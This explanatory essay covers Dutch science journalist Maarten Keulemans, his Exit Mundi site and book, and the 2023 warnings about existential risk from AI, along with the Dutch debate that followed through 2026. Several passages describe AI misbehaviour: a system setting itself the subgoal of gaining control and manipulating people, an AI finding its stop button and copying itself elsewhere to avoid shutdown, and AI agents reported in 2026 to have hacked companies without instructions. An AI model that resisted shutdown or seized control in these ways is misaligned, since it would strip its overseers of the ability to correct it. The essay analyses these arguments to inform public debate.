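# Maarten Keulemans and the 2023 warnings about existential risk from AI

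## Keulemans's earlier writing about the end of the world

Maarten Keulemans is a Dutch science journalist and science editor at the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. In 2001 he started Exit Mundi, a website about ways the world could end, and in 2008 he turned it into a book. In 2023, AI brought the subject back into the news. An open letter called for a pause in AI training, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and a one-sentence statement listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Readers wondering how Keulemans covered those warnings might look at Exit Mundi first.

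*De Volkskrant* is a national daily for a general readership. It also publishes political investigations. According to HP/De Tijd's *‘Stel je niet zo aan’* (2026), one from February 2026 led a candidate for junior minister to withdraw and leave parliament. Journa, a site that collects journalists' articles, counts 1,274 by Keulemans. He gives his job there as *wetenschapsredacteur*, which is usually translated as "science editor", but the Dutch word covers staff writers on a science desk and doesn't imply that the person runs it. He also calls himself a fact-checker and uses a motto from the Victorian statistician Francis Galton: "Whenever and wherever you can, count." His articles include comments from academics. Wageningen University & Research's *Media contributions*, for instance, lists a comment by Guido van der Werf in a Keulemans article of November 2023, though nothing in the entry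 connects that article with AI.

Keulemans has a history degree and took additional courses in anthropology. In *Oeps, ik ben een identiteitsfraudeur!*, Keulemans (2026) recalls that his thesis traced much of what people now think of as African voodoo, such as sticking pins in dolls, back to old European superstition. One of his first publications, an essay that came out while he was still a student, disputed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's argument that liberal democracy was the end point of history. He then went into journalism, with an early job at *Delta*, the university paper in Delft.

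### Three terms from the debate about AI

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, similarly defines it as a risk of extinction or of an event that would "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild, because the loss of potential would not be permanent. A future in which everybody lives but nobody can ever again change how the world is run would count as existential.

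Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. Stephen Hawking pointed out that no physical law stops particles from forming something that computes better than a human brain, so the idea isn't obviously absurd. The argument that superintelligence poses an existential risk takes more steps. Such a system might have goals that differ from ours, and nobody currently knows how to rule that out. It would also be better than its makers at planning, research and persuasion, so people might not notice the problem in time or be able to correct the system once they did. If they failed, the loss might be permanent. Each of these steps is open to dispute, and someone can accept that superintelligence is possible without accepting the rest.

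Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, disinformation and concentration of power. People can worry about both these harms and extinction, but they argue over which should come first because attention and political effort are limited.

### Exit Mundi

Keulemans started the site for fun. As a science journalist he kept coming across scenarios for the end of the world. Some were familiar, like supervolcanoes and black holes. Others were much less familiar, like mass suicide or the Big Crunch, in which the universe stops expanding and collapses. He began to collect them, and fans helped him find more. He wrote the site in English, kept it low-profile and did not try to make money from it.

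Craig Blamer described the site in *Exit Mundi*, a short notice in the News & Review, a Californian paper, in 2006. Visitors could browse the calamities by type, and each came with joking commentary and links to the science behind it. Blamer's examples include comet and asteroid strikes, mass sterility, "nano-carnivores" and a "zombiegeddon".

The nano-carnivores are presumably a version of grey goo, microscopic machines that keep copying themselves, using whatever they touch as raw material. Such machines could cause a disaster without being intelligent if nobody could stop them from copying themselves.

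Exit Mundi covered real dangers, such as asteroid impacts, alongside fictional ones, such as zombies, and gave even the fictional scenarios a detailed treatment with a good deal of research. This is a large part of why the site was fun to read, but it also makes the site a poor guide to what to worry about, because how carefully a writer works out a scenario has no bearing on how likely it is.

A reader who went by the level of detail alone could learn how the world might end without learning whether to worry about it. This hardly matters on a humorous website, but it would matter much more in news coverage of a warning, where readers mostly need to know how likely the danger is and how soon it could come.

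The scenarios on the site covered an enormous range of time scales. MetaFilter's *Exit Mundi* (2020), a post on a discussion forum, links to six of them, with titles like "Oops!", "Crumble!" and "Zzzz...". One commenter explained that the last of these takes place after the stars have gone out, when black holes have swept up most of the remaining matter and the universe has cooled to just above absolute zero. This is hardly an existential risk in the sense that matters to policymakers, because it isn't urgent and nothing can be done about it. Mass sterility, by contrast, sounds less spectacular and would leave the planet unharmed, but humanity would die out within a lifetime or so.

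The forum post is interesting for another reason too. Its writer called Exit Mundi "the original existential risk superfan home on the internet" and put it next to a timeline of how people came to think about human extinction and a link to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. So at least one reader saw the joke site and the academic field as belonging together. The first reply was less charmed. The commenter remembered people in Silicon Valley who fretted in public about malevolent AI or grey goo, and who then drove to work alone for forty-five minutes in gasoline cars. Climate damage is not a present harm of AI as defined above, but the complaint has the same form as the one about present harms, namely that a speculative danger is drawing attention away from one that is already under way. (The original poster answered that Exit Mundi did have a climate scenario, though Keulemans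 had not updated the site in years.)

### The book and its audience

In May 2008 the Dutch publisher A.W. Bruna published *Exit Mundi, het einde van de wereld. De beste 50 scenario's* ("the end of the world: the 50 best scenarios"). Keulemans had rewritten a selection from the site, with more careful research and more puns. The book reached the Dutch non-fiction bestseller lists and sold out two editions. In the introduction he wrote that he had sort of become "Mister Apocalypse". He had already discussed the subject on radio and television, and he went on to tour most of the Dutch universities and several arts festivals with a PowerPoint presentation and a few simple gimmicks. In Leiden in 2009, a group of artists turned the material into a series of frightening tableaux vivants.

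In June 2010 dtv published a German edition, which made the non-fiction chart of *Der Spiegel*. The German singer Bela B then recorded ten of the scenarios as a double CD, released in February 2011. He also toured fifteen venues in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, reading from the book and singing parts of it to the tune of R.E.M.'s "It's the End of the World as We Know It".

Reviewers mostly liked the tone. Blamer enjoyed the "almost demented glee" and the "lively, tongue-in-cheek patter", and magazines as different as *New Scientist* and *Playboy* praised the site. The praise from *New Scientist* suggests that the jokes did not put off readers who cared about the science.

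Keulemans was still giving talks about the book twelve years after it came out. The program for TU Delft's *Exhibition Preppers Paradise* (2020) lists him for twenty minutes at the opening on February 11. He had once been main editor of the university's paper. The exhibition, by the artist Art van Triest, was about people who stockpile supplies for the collapse of society. It closed the following month, when the coronavirus forced the library hosting it to close to visitors.

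By 2023, Keulemans had been familiar with human extinction as a subject for popular science for more than twenty years, which was probably rare among newspaper journalists. Only something he said or wrote about the AI warnings themselves could show what he thought of them. His earlier work on supervolcanoes and asteroids may have made it easier for him to take another scenario seriously, or he may have seen so many that one more didn't concern him. The humor in that work fits either possibility, since people joke about what frightens them as well as about what they find silly.

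## What Keulemans reported about the three warnings

No article by Keulemans about the pause letter, Hinton's departure or the extinction statement has turned up, though he may have covered all three. It is therefore unclear which experts he quoted, if any, how much space he gave skeptics, or whether he explained how AI could lead to a catastrophe. The article count on Journa doesn't show what his articles are about, and according to his profile there he also makes vlogs, blogs and columns.

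Universities' lists of their academics' press appearances are of limited help in establishing what Keulemans reported. In the entry from Wageningen University & Research, the only clue to the subject of his article is its headline, "Manifeste onzin" ("manifest nonsense"). The University of Amsterdam's *2023 in the media* (2023) lists an item in *de Volkskrant* in which the computer scientist Marcel Worring discussed the temporary withdrawal of an AI database, but it doesn't name the reporter. Colleagues of Keulemans, such as Laurens Verhagen, also write about AI, so someone else could easily have written the item.

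### An article about Nick Bostrom in 2015

Keulemans had written about AI and human extinction eight years before the warnings. On May 8, 2015, *de Volkskrant* published his article "Kan de mens worden uitgeroeid door machines?" ("Can machines wipe out humanity?"). Disch (2015), in *Kunstmatige Intelligentie*, cites it as one of many newspaper responses to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Disch adds that the article centered on an interview with Bostrom.

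Little else about the article is certain. Interviews usually give most of the space to the person answering, but Keulemans may have pressed Bostrom hard or included someone who disagreed. The question in the headline doesn't show whether he did, and at many newspapers an editor writes the headlines.

According to a summary by Disch, then a philosophy student in Leiden, Bostrom argues that an AI that matched humans in every area could start to improve itself, and that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. The result might be superintelligence. Bostrom then argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Suppose somebody gives a superintelligence the job of calculating the digits of pi. The job never ends, and more computers always help, so the system might get rid of humanity to make room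 for them, even if it didn't hate anyone.

The orthogonality thesis is an answer to people who expect a very intelligent machine to be wise or kind as well. It doesn't show that anybody will build a machine with a dangerous goal. To conclude that, one also has to believe that good goals are hard to specify. Disch also gives an example of this, in which a machine told to make people happy might kill one person if that made the others happier overall. Bostrom suggested having the machine work out what people value from their choices, instead of giving it a fixed list of rules. Disch thought the danger worth preparing for, but still ended the thesis by telling readers not to be afraid of AI.

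It is unknown how much of this reached Keulemans's readers. Much of what the signatories and Hinton said in 2023 was based on the same ideas, though by then some of the people expressing them were building the systems.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was about a week old. The signatories wanted the pause to begin immediately, include every major developer, and be publicly verifiable. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose it. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

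The threshold is imprecise. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a lab could not be sure beforehand whether its next system would fall under the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers consider a good proxy for power, but didn't name an amount. OpenAI had also kept the figure for GPT-4 secret, which would have made it hard for outsiders to determine the threshold.

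The main reason the signatories gave was competition. They described labs in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". They then asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of our civilization. Propaganda is a present harm and job loss is at least a familiar worry, while being replaced or permanently losing control is an existential risk. A journalist could honestly have led with either kind of danger. The letter's references are just as mixed, with one footnote citing both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models.

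The signatories did not explain step by step how a system more powerful than GPT-4 would bring any of this about. They relied on the more cautious principle that labs should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and replied, "That point is now."

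During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to agree on safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. The institute cited as a precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which a system must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". This standard seems much weaker, since a system could pose a reasonable risk without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

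Some people feared that other countries would catch up during the pause, and the institute answered that it was too short for that. But six months may also have been too short to set up new regulators, liability rules and a system for tracking computing power, all of which the signatories wanted. The institute admitted that this work would take longer and hoped that a pause would help create the political will for it. It also suspected that the labs would privately welcome a pause, because each felt pressure to keep up with the others.

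The institute denied neglecting present harms. It pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive", but that doesn't settle which should come first.

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories had no part in the drafting, and the institute acknowledged that not all of them agreed with every word. When Kahn (2023) reported on the letter on March 29, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few early signatures were fake because somebody had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to verify signatures. By May 5, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

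A number like that means many people were worried, but it is weak evidence about the danger itself. The institute's selection of prominent signatories includes both the author of a standard AI textbook and a children's book author. In September The Guardian (2023) put the total above 30,000 and reported that no pause had followed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, said he hadn't expected the companies to stop and blamed a "race to the bottom" between them.

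### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton was not among the signatories. His research on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of many connections between simple units, laid the groundwork for systems like ChatGPT. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for this work. On May 1, 2023, the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google.

Hinton gave several reasons for leaving Google. One was his age. "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," he says in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", as he wrote on Twitter the same day, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He was correcting the impression that he had left in order to criticize the company, which he said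 had "acted very responsibly". He told the BBC that the good things he had to say about Google would be more credible if he no longer worked there. It would therefore have been accurate to report in a headline that Hinton quit and warned of danger, but not that he quit in protest.

By 2023 Hinton had also changed his mind about digital intelligence. For most of his career he had thought that computer models were no match for the brain, and that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. What a neural network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Developers can run many copies of the same network, let each learn from different data, and combine what they have learned. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton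 is sounding the alarm on AI* that he contrasted this with human teaching, saying that if he knew a lot about quantum mechanics, passing it on to somebody else would be "a long, painful process".

This difference is real, but it applies mostly to training. The chatbots of 2023 did not normally change their weights while talking to users, so a conversation with one copy didn't instantly teach the others anything. The argument is also stronger for knowledge than for reasoning. Hinton said that GPT-4 knew far more than any person but was worse at reasoning, and that the systems were not yet more intelligent than us. He was worried because they were improving so fast.

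Unlike the letter's signatories, Hinton described how AI could cause a disaster. At a conference two days after the *Times* article, he said that sooner or later someone would give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps toward whatever goal they have. He said some versions of ChatGPT could already do this. Because more control is useful for nearly any goal, a system might well make gaining control a subgoal. The machine that calculates pi is an extreme example. A system wouldn't need a body to succeed. If it had read every novel and all of Machiavelli, it could be very good at manipulating people, and if it couldn't "directly pull levers" it could get us to pull them.

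The main question is how far a system would take this. People also find money and influence useful for almost everything, and most of them don't try to take over the world. Hinton said we would be in trouble *if* the systems got carried away with gaining control. He described robots with their own subgoals to the BBC as a "nightmare scenario" and imagined a leader like Vladimir Putin deciding to build them. The danger in that example starts with a person, so a reporter who quoted only that would have given readers a rather different idea of what Hinton feared.

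His views on a pause are harder to summarize. While at Google he had not wanted to criticize it or other companies in public, which may be why he hadn't signed the letter. After leaving, he told the BBC that AI would bring more benefits than risks in the shorter term, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", and that if the US stopped, China would get a big lead. At the conference he conceded that stopping might be rational, but thought it naive to expect. He had told the *Times*, however, that companies shouldn't scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. Perhaps he meant that development should continue without ever larger models, or perhaps he hadn't quite made up his mind. He said he had no simple solution, only the hope that countries would cooperate because a takeover would be bad for all of them.

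### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton is the first signatory, followed by Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and the climate activist Bill McKibben appear further down the list.

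The sentence is short on purpose. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and what to do. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also hoped to correct the belief that only a handful of "doomers" had such worries, since many people in the field shared them in private. The approach seems to have worked. Few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter, while the new statement had more than 350 signatures from executives, researchers and engineers on the first day. The statement also suited Hinton, who could sign it without endorsing a pause.

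The drawback was that the statement leaves out how AI would cause extinction, how likely this is, and when it might happen. It also omits the other kind of existential risk, a permanent loss of control.

The comparison with nuclear war makes it easy to miss that the statement gives no probability. One can consistently think that extinction from AI is unlikely and still want to make preventing it a priority. A one percent chance of losing all eight billion people means an average of 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. A skeptic could answer that nobody knows how to arrive at the one percent, and that with stakes this high, even a tiny made-up probability would make almost any scenario a priority. The signatories didn't have to take a position on this.

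The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement itself. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about size, and it described the coalition of signatories as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. A list of signatures can establish that experts are worried, but the experts could all be wrong. The center also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future, which is further evidence of worry. A journalist working from the press release could easily have reported a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

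In the release, Hendrycks acknowledged malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. He argued for also acting early on the risk of extinction, since pandemics had not been "on the public's radar" before COVID-19 either. The analogy supports preparing for dangers that the public overlooks, but it helps less in deciding which ones to prepare for, because pandemics, unlike extinction from AI, had happened many times before.

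LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and then Meta's head of AI research, had not signed, and neither had any of Meta's leaders. Roose gives skeptics one short paragraph, in which he says that some of them thought AI was still too immature to threaten humanity's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers from existing systems. He also writes that researchers who expect AI to cause great disruption within a few years sometimes "stop short of explaining how that would happen". A reporter who wanted to give readers an explanation had to find it elsewhere, for instance in Hinton's talk earlier that month or in the work of Bostrom, the subject of Keulemans's 2015 article.

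## Dutch experts and press coverage as a comparison

Dutch reporters who wanted comment on the warnings in 2023 could ask several researchers in the Netherlands who had strong views. These researchers disagreed about how big the danger was and even about what it was. Anyone judging a newspaper's choice of sources has to know who else the reporter could have asked.

### Two signatories in Eindhoven

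Wim Nuijten, the scientific director of the AI institute at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Daniel Kapitan, a fellow there, signed the pause letter. They explained why about a month later in *AI has the potential to save humanity*, an article in the university's paper, Cursor.

Nuijten worried that nobody knew what happened inside GPT-4. Its developers understood the architecture, but not why the system gave a particular answer. A later system with general intelligence might make its own plans. It might decide to end war by shutting down arms factories, or object to how we treat cows and pigs, and conclude step by step that having people on this earth isn't sensible. Unlike Bostrom's machine that calculates pi, this one would act on moral views that many people share.

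The EU's draft AI Act required a stop button, but Nuijten thought that a smart enough system might discover it and put copies of itself elsewhere. Researchers had done little work on alignment, or making systems act in line with human values, and he didn't expect them to solve it soon. His estimate of how long general intelligence could take to arrive had dropped from forty or fifty years to perhaps under twenty. He hoped that in thirty years people would reread the letter and laugh.

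Kapitan had other reasons. He had doubted that language models would overtake his own work until one did in January 2023. It bothered him most that companies kept GPT-4 a black box and cited commercial interests when researchers wanted to open it. He wanted them to publish the architecture for peer review. He also wanted Europe to replicate such a system in the open for 20 to 30 million euros, his estimate of what one cost, and lawmakers to split up the big technology companies, which fund large AI projects with profits from other products.

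Nuijten opposed publishing the architecture, which he compared to making it easy for many small groups to build nuclear weapons. So two signatories from the same institute wanted opposite things, because one mainly feared the system and the other mainly feared the companies. A reporter who quoted only one of them would have misled readers about why people signed.

They also disagreed about whether people could stop a dangerous AI. Kapitan considered the climate a bigger problem, since AI is "all just code and infrastructure that you can switch off". Nuijten doubted that it could be switched off. Even so, if the pause didn't happen, Kapitan was willing to accept a categorical ban on such systems, followed by a gradual and controlled introduction.

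### Two critics of the warnings

Roel Dobbe of TU Delft studies how organizations build AI into critical processes. After Hinton left Google, Dobbe told Computable, a trade publication for IT professionals, that Hinton's attitude was hypocritical. He said that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she and her colleagues raised the dangers of large AI models, and that Hinton, who also worked there, neither spoke about those dangers nor stood up for her. Dobbe was also annoyed that Hinton had since told CNN that such concerns were less existential than his own.

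This may be a fair criticism of Hinton, but a late warning can still be correct. He changed his mind about how soon machines could overtake us, which would explain why he hadn't warned of superintelligence earlier. It would not explain his silence about Gebru, whose concerns didn't depend on superintelligence.

Dobbe's stronger argument was about present harms. He listed AI's impact on the environment and the energy transition, the neglect of minority languages, the use of AI to influence elections, and the psychological damage to underpaid workers who label data, often in former colonies. He called these "existing existential dangers", using "existential" much more broadly than usual. He also cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of how badly automated government can go wrong.

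Both kinds of risk can be real. Evidence that data labelers are exhausted does not count against a future loss of control, or vice versa. But the two risks did compete for attention. Dobbe said that the officials responsible for digital policy were so busy with questions from parliament that they hardly got around to making policy. Some measures would help with both risks. Dobbe wanted people to keep control of vital systems and the government to develop standards rather than leave them to the industry. Someone worried about superintelligence could support that too.

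The philosopher Gerben Bakker argued in *EW Magazine* that fear of a Terminator blinds us to more immediate forms of dependence. He thought superintelligence was still far off and said that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted this. But he expected chatbots to soon do children's homework with them, and thought people might wear a device that instantly answers every question. Eventually we would ask how to keep up with technology instead of how it serves us. He thought this could split society between people who embrace AI and people who want to free themselves from it, some by force.

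These questions would be worth asking even if superintelligence were near. Bakker's account of the warnings is weaker. He described the extinction statement as a call to halt AI development, which it wasn't. Readers who think taking the risk seriously requires a halt may be quicker to dismiss it. Zuckerberg was also an odd person to cite. If executives have a financial interest in exaggerating what AI can do, they may also have one in reassuring the public.

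### How two magazines framed the dispute

*Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("superintelligence run amok"), an article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* (van Heezik, 2023), is mainly about the suspicion about company interests. It describes existential risk as a cause taken up by a movement with a strong lobby, and then presents critics who think this lobby mostly helps the big technology companies. According to Dobbe, talk of superintelligence lets the companies shift attention from current problems to potential ones and so avoid regulation.

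Van Heezik's best evidence is about what politicians and companies did. In a speech in October 2023, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement and promised not to rush to regulate. OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the dangers of AI with politicians while his company successfully lobbied to keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk category in the AI Act. Van Heezik also traces funding from technology billionaires to research institutes, think tanks and student fellowships. This evidence shows who benefits and who pays, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary. Van Heezik adds that the funding doesn't amount to a conspiracy, since the billionaires compete with one another.

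The article presents the other side mainly through Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the protest group Pause AI. Dobbe and other critics said there was no scientific evidence for high estimates of the chance of extinction. Meindertsma asked how much that mattered when the stakes were so high, and thought a conceivable disaster was reason enough for research and precaution. His more concrete worry, which didn't involve superintelligence, was that an AI better than a good hacker at finding security holes could let anyone write a virus that disabled most of the world's devices, and with them the food supply.

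Dobbe also rejected alignment as a solution. He said there is no safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use a thing and in what context. That principle is sensible for most software, but it is harder to apply to a system that, unlike a hammer, sets its own subgoals. Even then, its safety still depends a lot on what people connect it to.

Meindertsma, one of the initiators of a Dutch petition from June 2023, gave existential risk a larger place in the first draft. He expected fewer people to sign that version, so the final text put much more weight on prejudice, disinformation and privacy. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and the technology institute Waag still refused to sign. This seems to be the petition that, according to Dommering (2023), campaigners presented to parliament on June 13 and explained in *de Volkskrant* the same day. If so,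 the newspaper's readers saw a version of the warning already adapted to Dutch skepticism.

In March 2024 the magazine *Vrij Nederland* published *Spookverhalen over AI vinden gretig aftrek* (van den Bos, 2024), with a contribution from Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Nuijten's university. According to the headline, ghost stories about AI are in great demand and this "is not without risk", which presents the stories themselves as the danger. "Ghost stories" is a less neutral label than *De Groene*'s "movement", because it implies that the fears are unfounded.

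### Research on Dutch coverage

Two magazine articles are too few to show what the Dutch press as a whole was like. The Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, had warned before ChatGPT existed that excessive expectations and exaggerated fears were distorting the discussion of AI in the Netherlands. In late 2023, a journalism research group at Fontys, a university of applied sciences, took up this warning in Ontwerpen aan de journalistiek's *Bepaalt journalistieke aandacht voor AI het denken in Nederland?* and linked the unrealistic hope and fear to the growing number of articles about AI.

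The link is plausible, but the group gives no measurement of Dutch articles to support it. The council's warning, as quoted there, is about the national discussion in general, which includes more people than journalists. It also came too early to be evidence about anyone's coverage of the three warnings.

Most of the studies the group reviews are about other countries. Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman of Utrecht University examined how outlets such as *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* wrote about AI. They found a lot of coverage of its economic, cultural, social and political effects and much less of its effect on the climate. Lea Köstler and Ringo Ossewaarde studied four German newspapers, which tended to connect AI with the country's industrial past and so put pressure on the government to join the global AI economy. A study from Radboud University covered national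 and local Dutch media but identified only broad themes. Nobody had yet investigated which AI narratives Dutch journalists criticized and which they perpetuated.

Studies of other new technologies, such as care robots and nanotechnology, suggest that journalists favor stories about very good or very bad effects. They tend to describe benefits as progress for society and drawbacks as risks to individuals. Extinction would affect everyone, so it doesn't fit this pattern, and the findings may not apply to coverage of the 2023 warnings.

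Even an excellent study of Dutch newspapers would provide little information about one journalist. If it found that most articles on extinction quoted no skeptics, a particular reporter could still have quoted three. The average would be a useful baseline, but researchers would have to analyze the reporter's own articles in the same way, recording who is quoted, at what length, and whether anyone explains how the disaster would happen. Counting themes wouldn't be enough, because an article that quotes Hinton to agree with him and one that quotes him to refute him could both be counted under "risk".

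### The Dutch debate in autumn 2026

The warnings returned in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported this. Bits of Freedom's *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026) ("now that the AI monster is turning on its maker") replied that AI was already killing people in Gaza and Iran, and that the executives only seemed alarmed now that they were at risk themselves. The group also mentioned data centers' use of energy and drinking water, and students who were losing the ability to think critically. American lobbying had helped delay full application of the AI Act to August 2028, and the law doesn't cover military use.

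In a letter to Vrij Nederland, the computer scientist Felienne Hermans and ten others criticized Dutch television's coverage of the subject and the technology commentator Alexander Klöpping, who had discussed the chance of extinction on a talk show almost unchallenged. They had never found a derivation of the 10 percent figure they thought he was referring to. They also argued that "smarter than humans" has no single meaning, that a system without a body can't panic, and that AI agents depend on ordinary infrastructure, such as network connections, which people can monitor and close.

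The complaint about the 10 percent is good. The point about panic is probably right too, but it doesn't make AI safe, since a system can pursue a harmful subgoal without feeling anything. "Smarter" is vague, but one can still check, task by task, whether machines do better than people. As for the infrastructure, people have to notice a problem before they can close a connection. According to the letter itself, good monitoring tools may have been missing when OpenAI's agents got out of hand that summer.

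Bert Hubert, a programmer whose software handles much of the internet's traffic, is an unusual skeptic because he grants that AI is impressive. In *Kunsten '92 praatje* (Hubert, 2026), a talk to people from the arts, he said he hated AI and that almost his whole profession had switched to it within a year and a half. He insisted that it wasn't intelligent, but said nobody could dismiss it as nonsense. A week later, in NPO Radio 1's *Techexpert Bert Hubert over waarschuwing AI-topmannen*, he called AI executives' warnings incoherent. He complained that they say their work is terribly dangerous and then propose to slow down so little that you would barely notice. He suspected the warnings were marketing ahead of stock market listings. But he accepted that AI could help with cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and he wanted governments to step in.

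In October, Hermans and Hubert discussed in HP/De Tijd's *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* (2026) whether the end of humanity was a realistic fear or something for a science fiction film. That month, Hermans (2026) argued in *Begin maar eens met het verbieden van AI-chatbots*, a column for *de Volkskrant*, that AI isn't inevitable and proposed a ban on chatbots that call themselves "I".

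The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, by contrast, came to take the danger seriously. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) recalls agreeing with critics who called AI a con and thinking that young researchers who worked on the danger were wasting their talent. He changed his mind after comparing predictions. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 by the prominent skeptic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who warns of catastrophe, had correctly predicted in 2021 that AI agents would be browsing the web by 2026. Bregman also cites AI's progress in research. OpenAI had published solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and at Anthropic the share of AI research tasks led by AI had risen from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

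This is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly, and weaker evidence that it will kill us. Bregman compares one side's worst forecaster with one of the other side's best. Dobbe, for instance, had said in 2023 that machines would inevitably excel at more and more tasks, while Meindertsma had thought that an AI capable of ending humanity might exist within a year. And someone who is good at predicting what systems can do isn't necessarily good at predicting what they will do with those abilities.

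Progress in AI has badly weakened Bakker's objection that superintelligence is too far off to discuss, and the related objection that talk of powerful AI is just hype. Kapitan's confidence in the off switch also looks less justified. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked companies without specific instructions to do so, much as Meindertsma had feared, although they were far from unstoppable and OpenAI ended its experiment. Hubert replied that nobody should be surprised when people connect a hacking system to the internet and it starts hacking. This supports Dobbe's view that context matters, but it isn't very reassuring if people keep connecting such systems.

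The objection about present harms is still as strong, and perhaps stronger, because far more people now use AI. Despite progress in AI, there is still no sound way to calculate the chance of extinction. In *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*, Miailhe argues for cooperation between the United States and China. The argument starts from Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent within thirty years, which is still one person's judgment.

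The objection about company interests has also survived, in a different form. In 2023 critics said that the companies used existential risk to avoid regulation, but by 2026 the same companies were asking to be regulated. In NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?*, the digital strategist Ilyaz Nasrullah called this a clever way to shift responsibility to the government, and wanted the companies to be legally liable for what their machines do. He may be right about their motives, but if avoiding rules and requesting them both count as signs of self-interest, almost anything the companies say could count too, so it makes more sense to look at which rules they lobby against.
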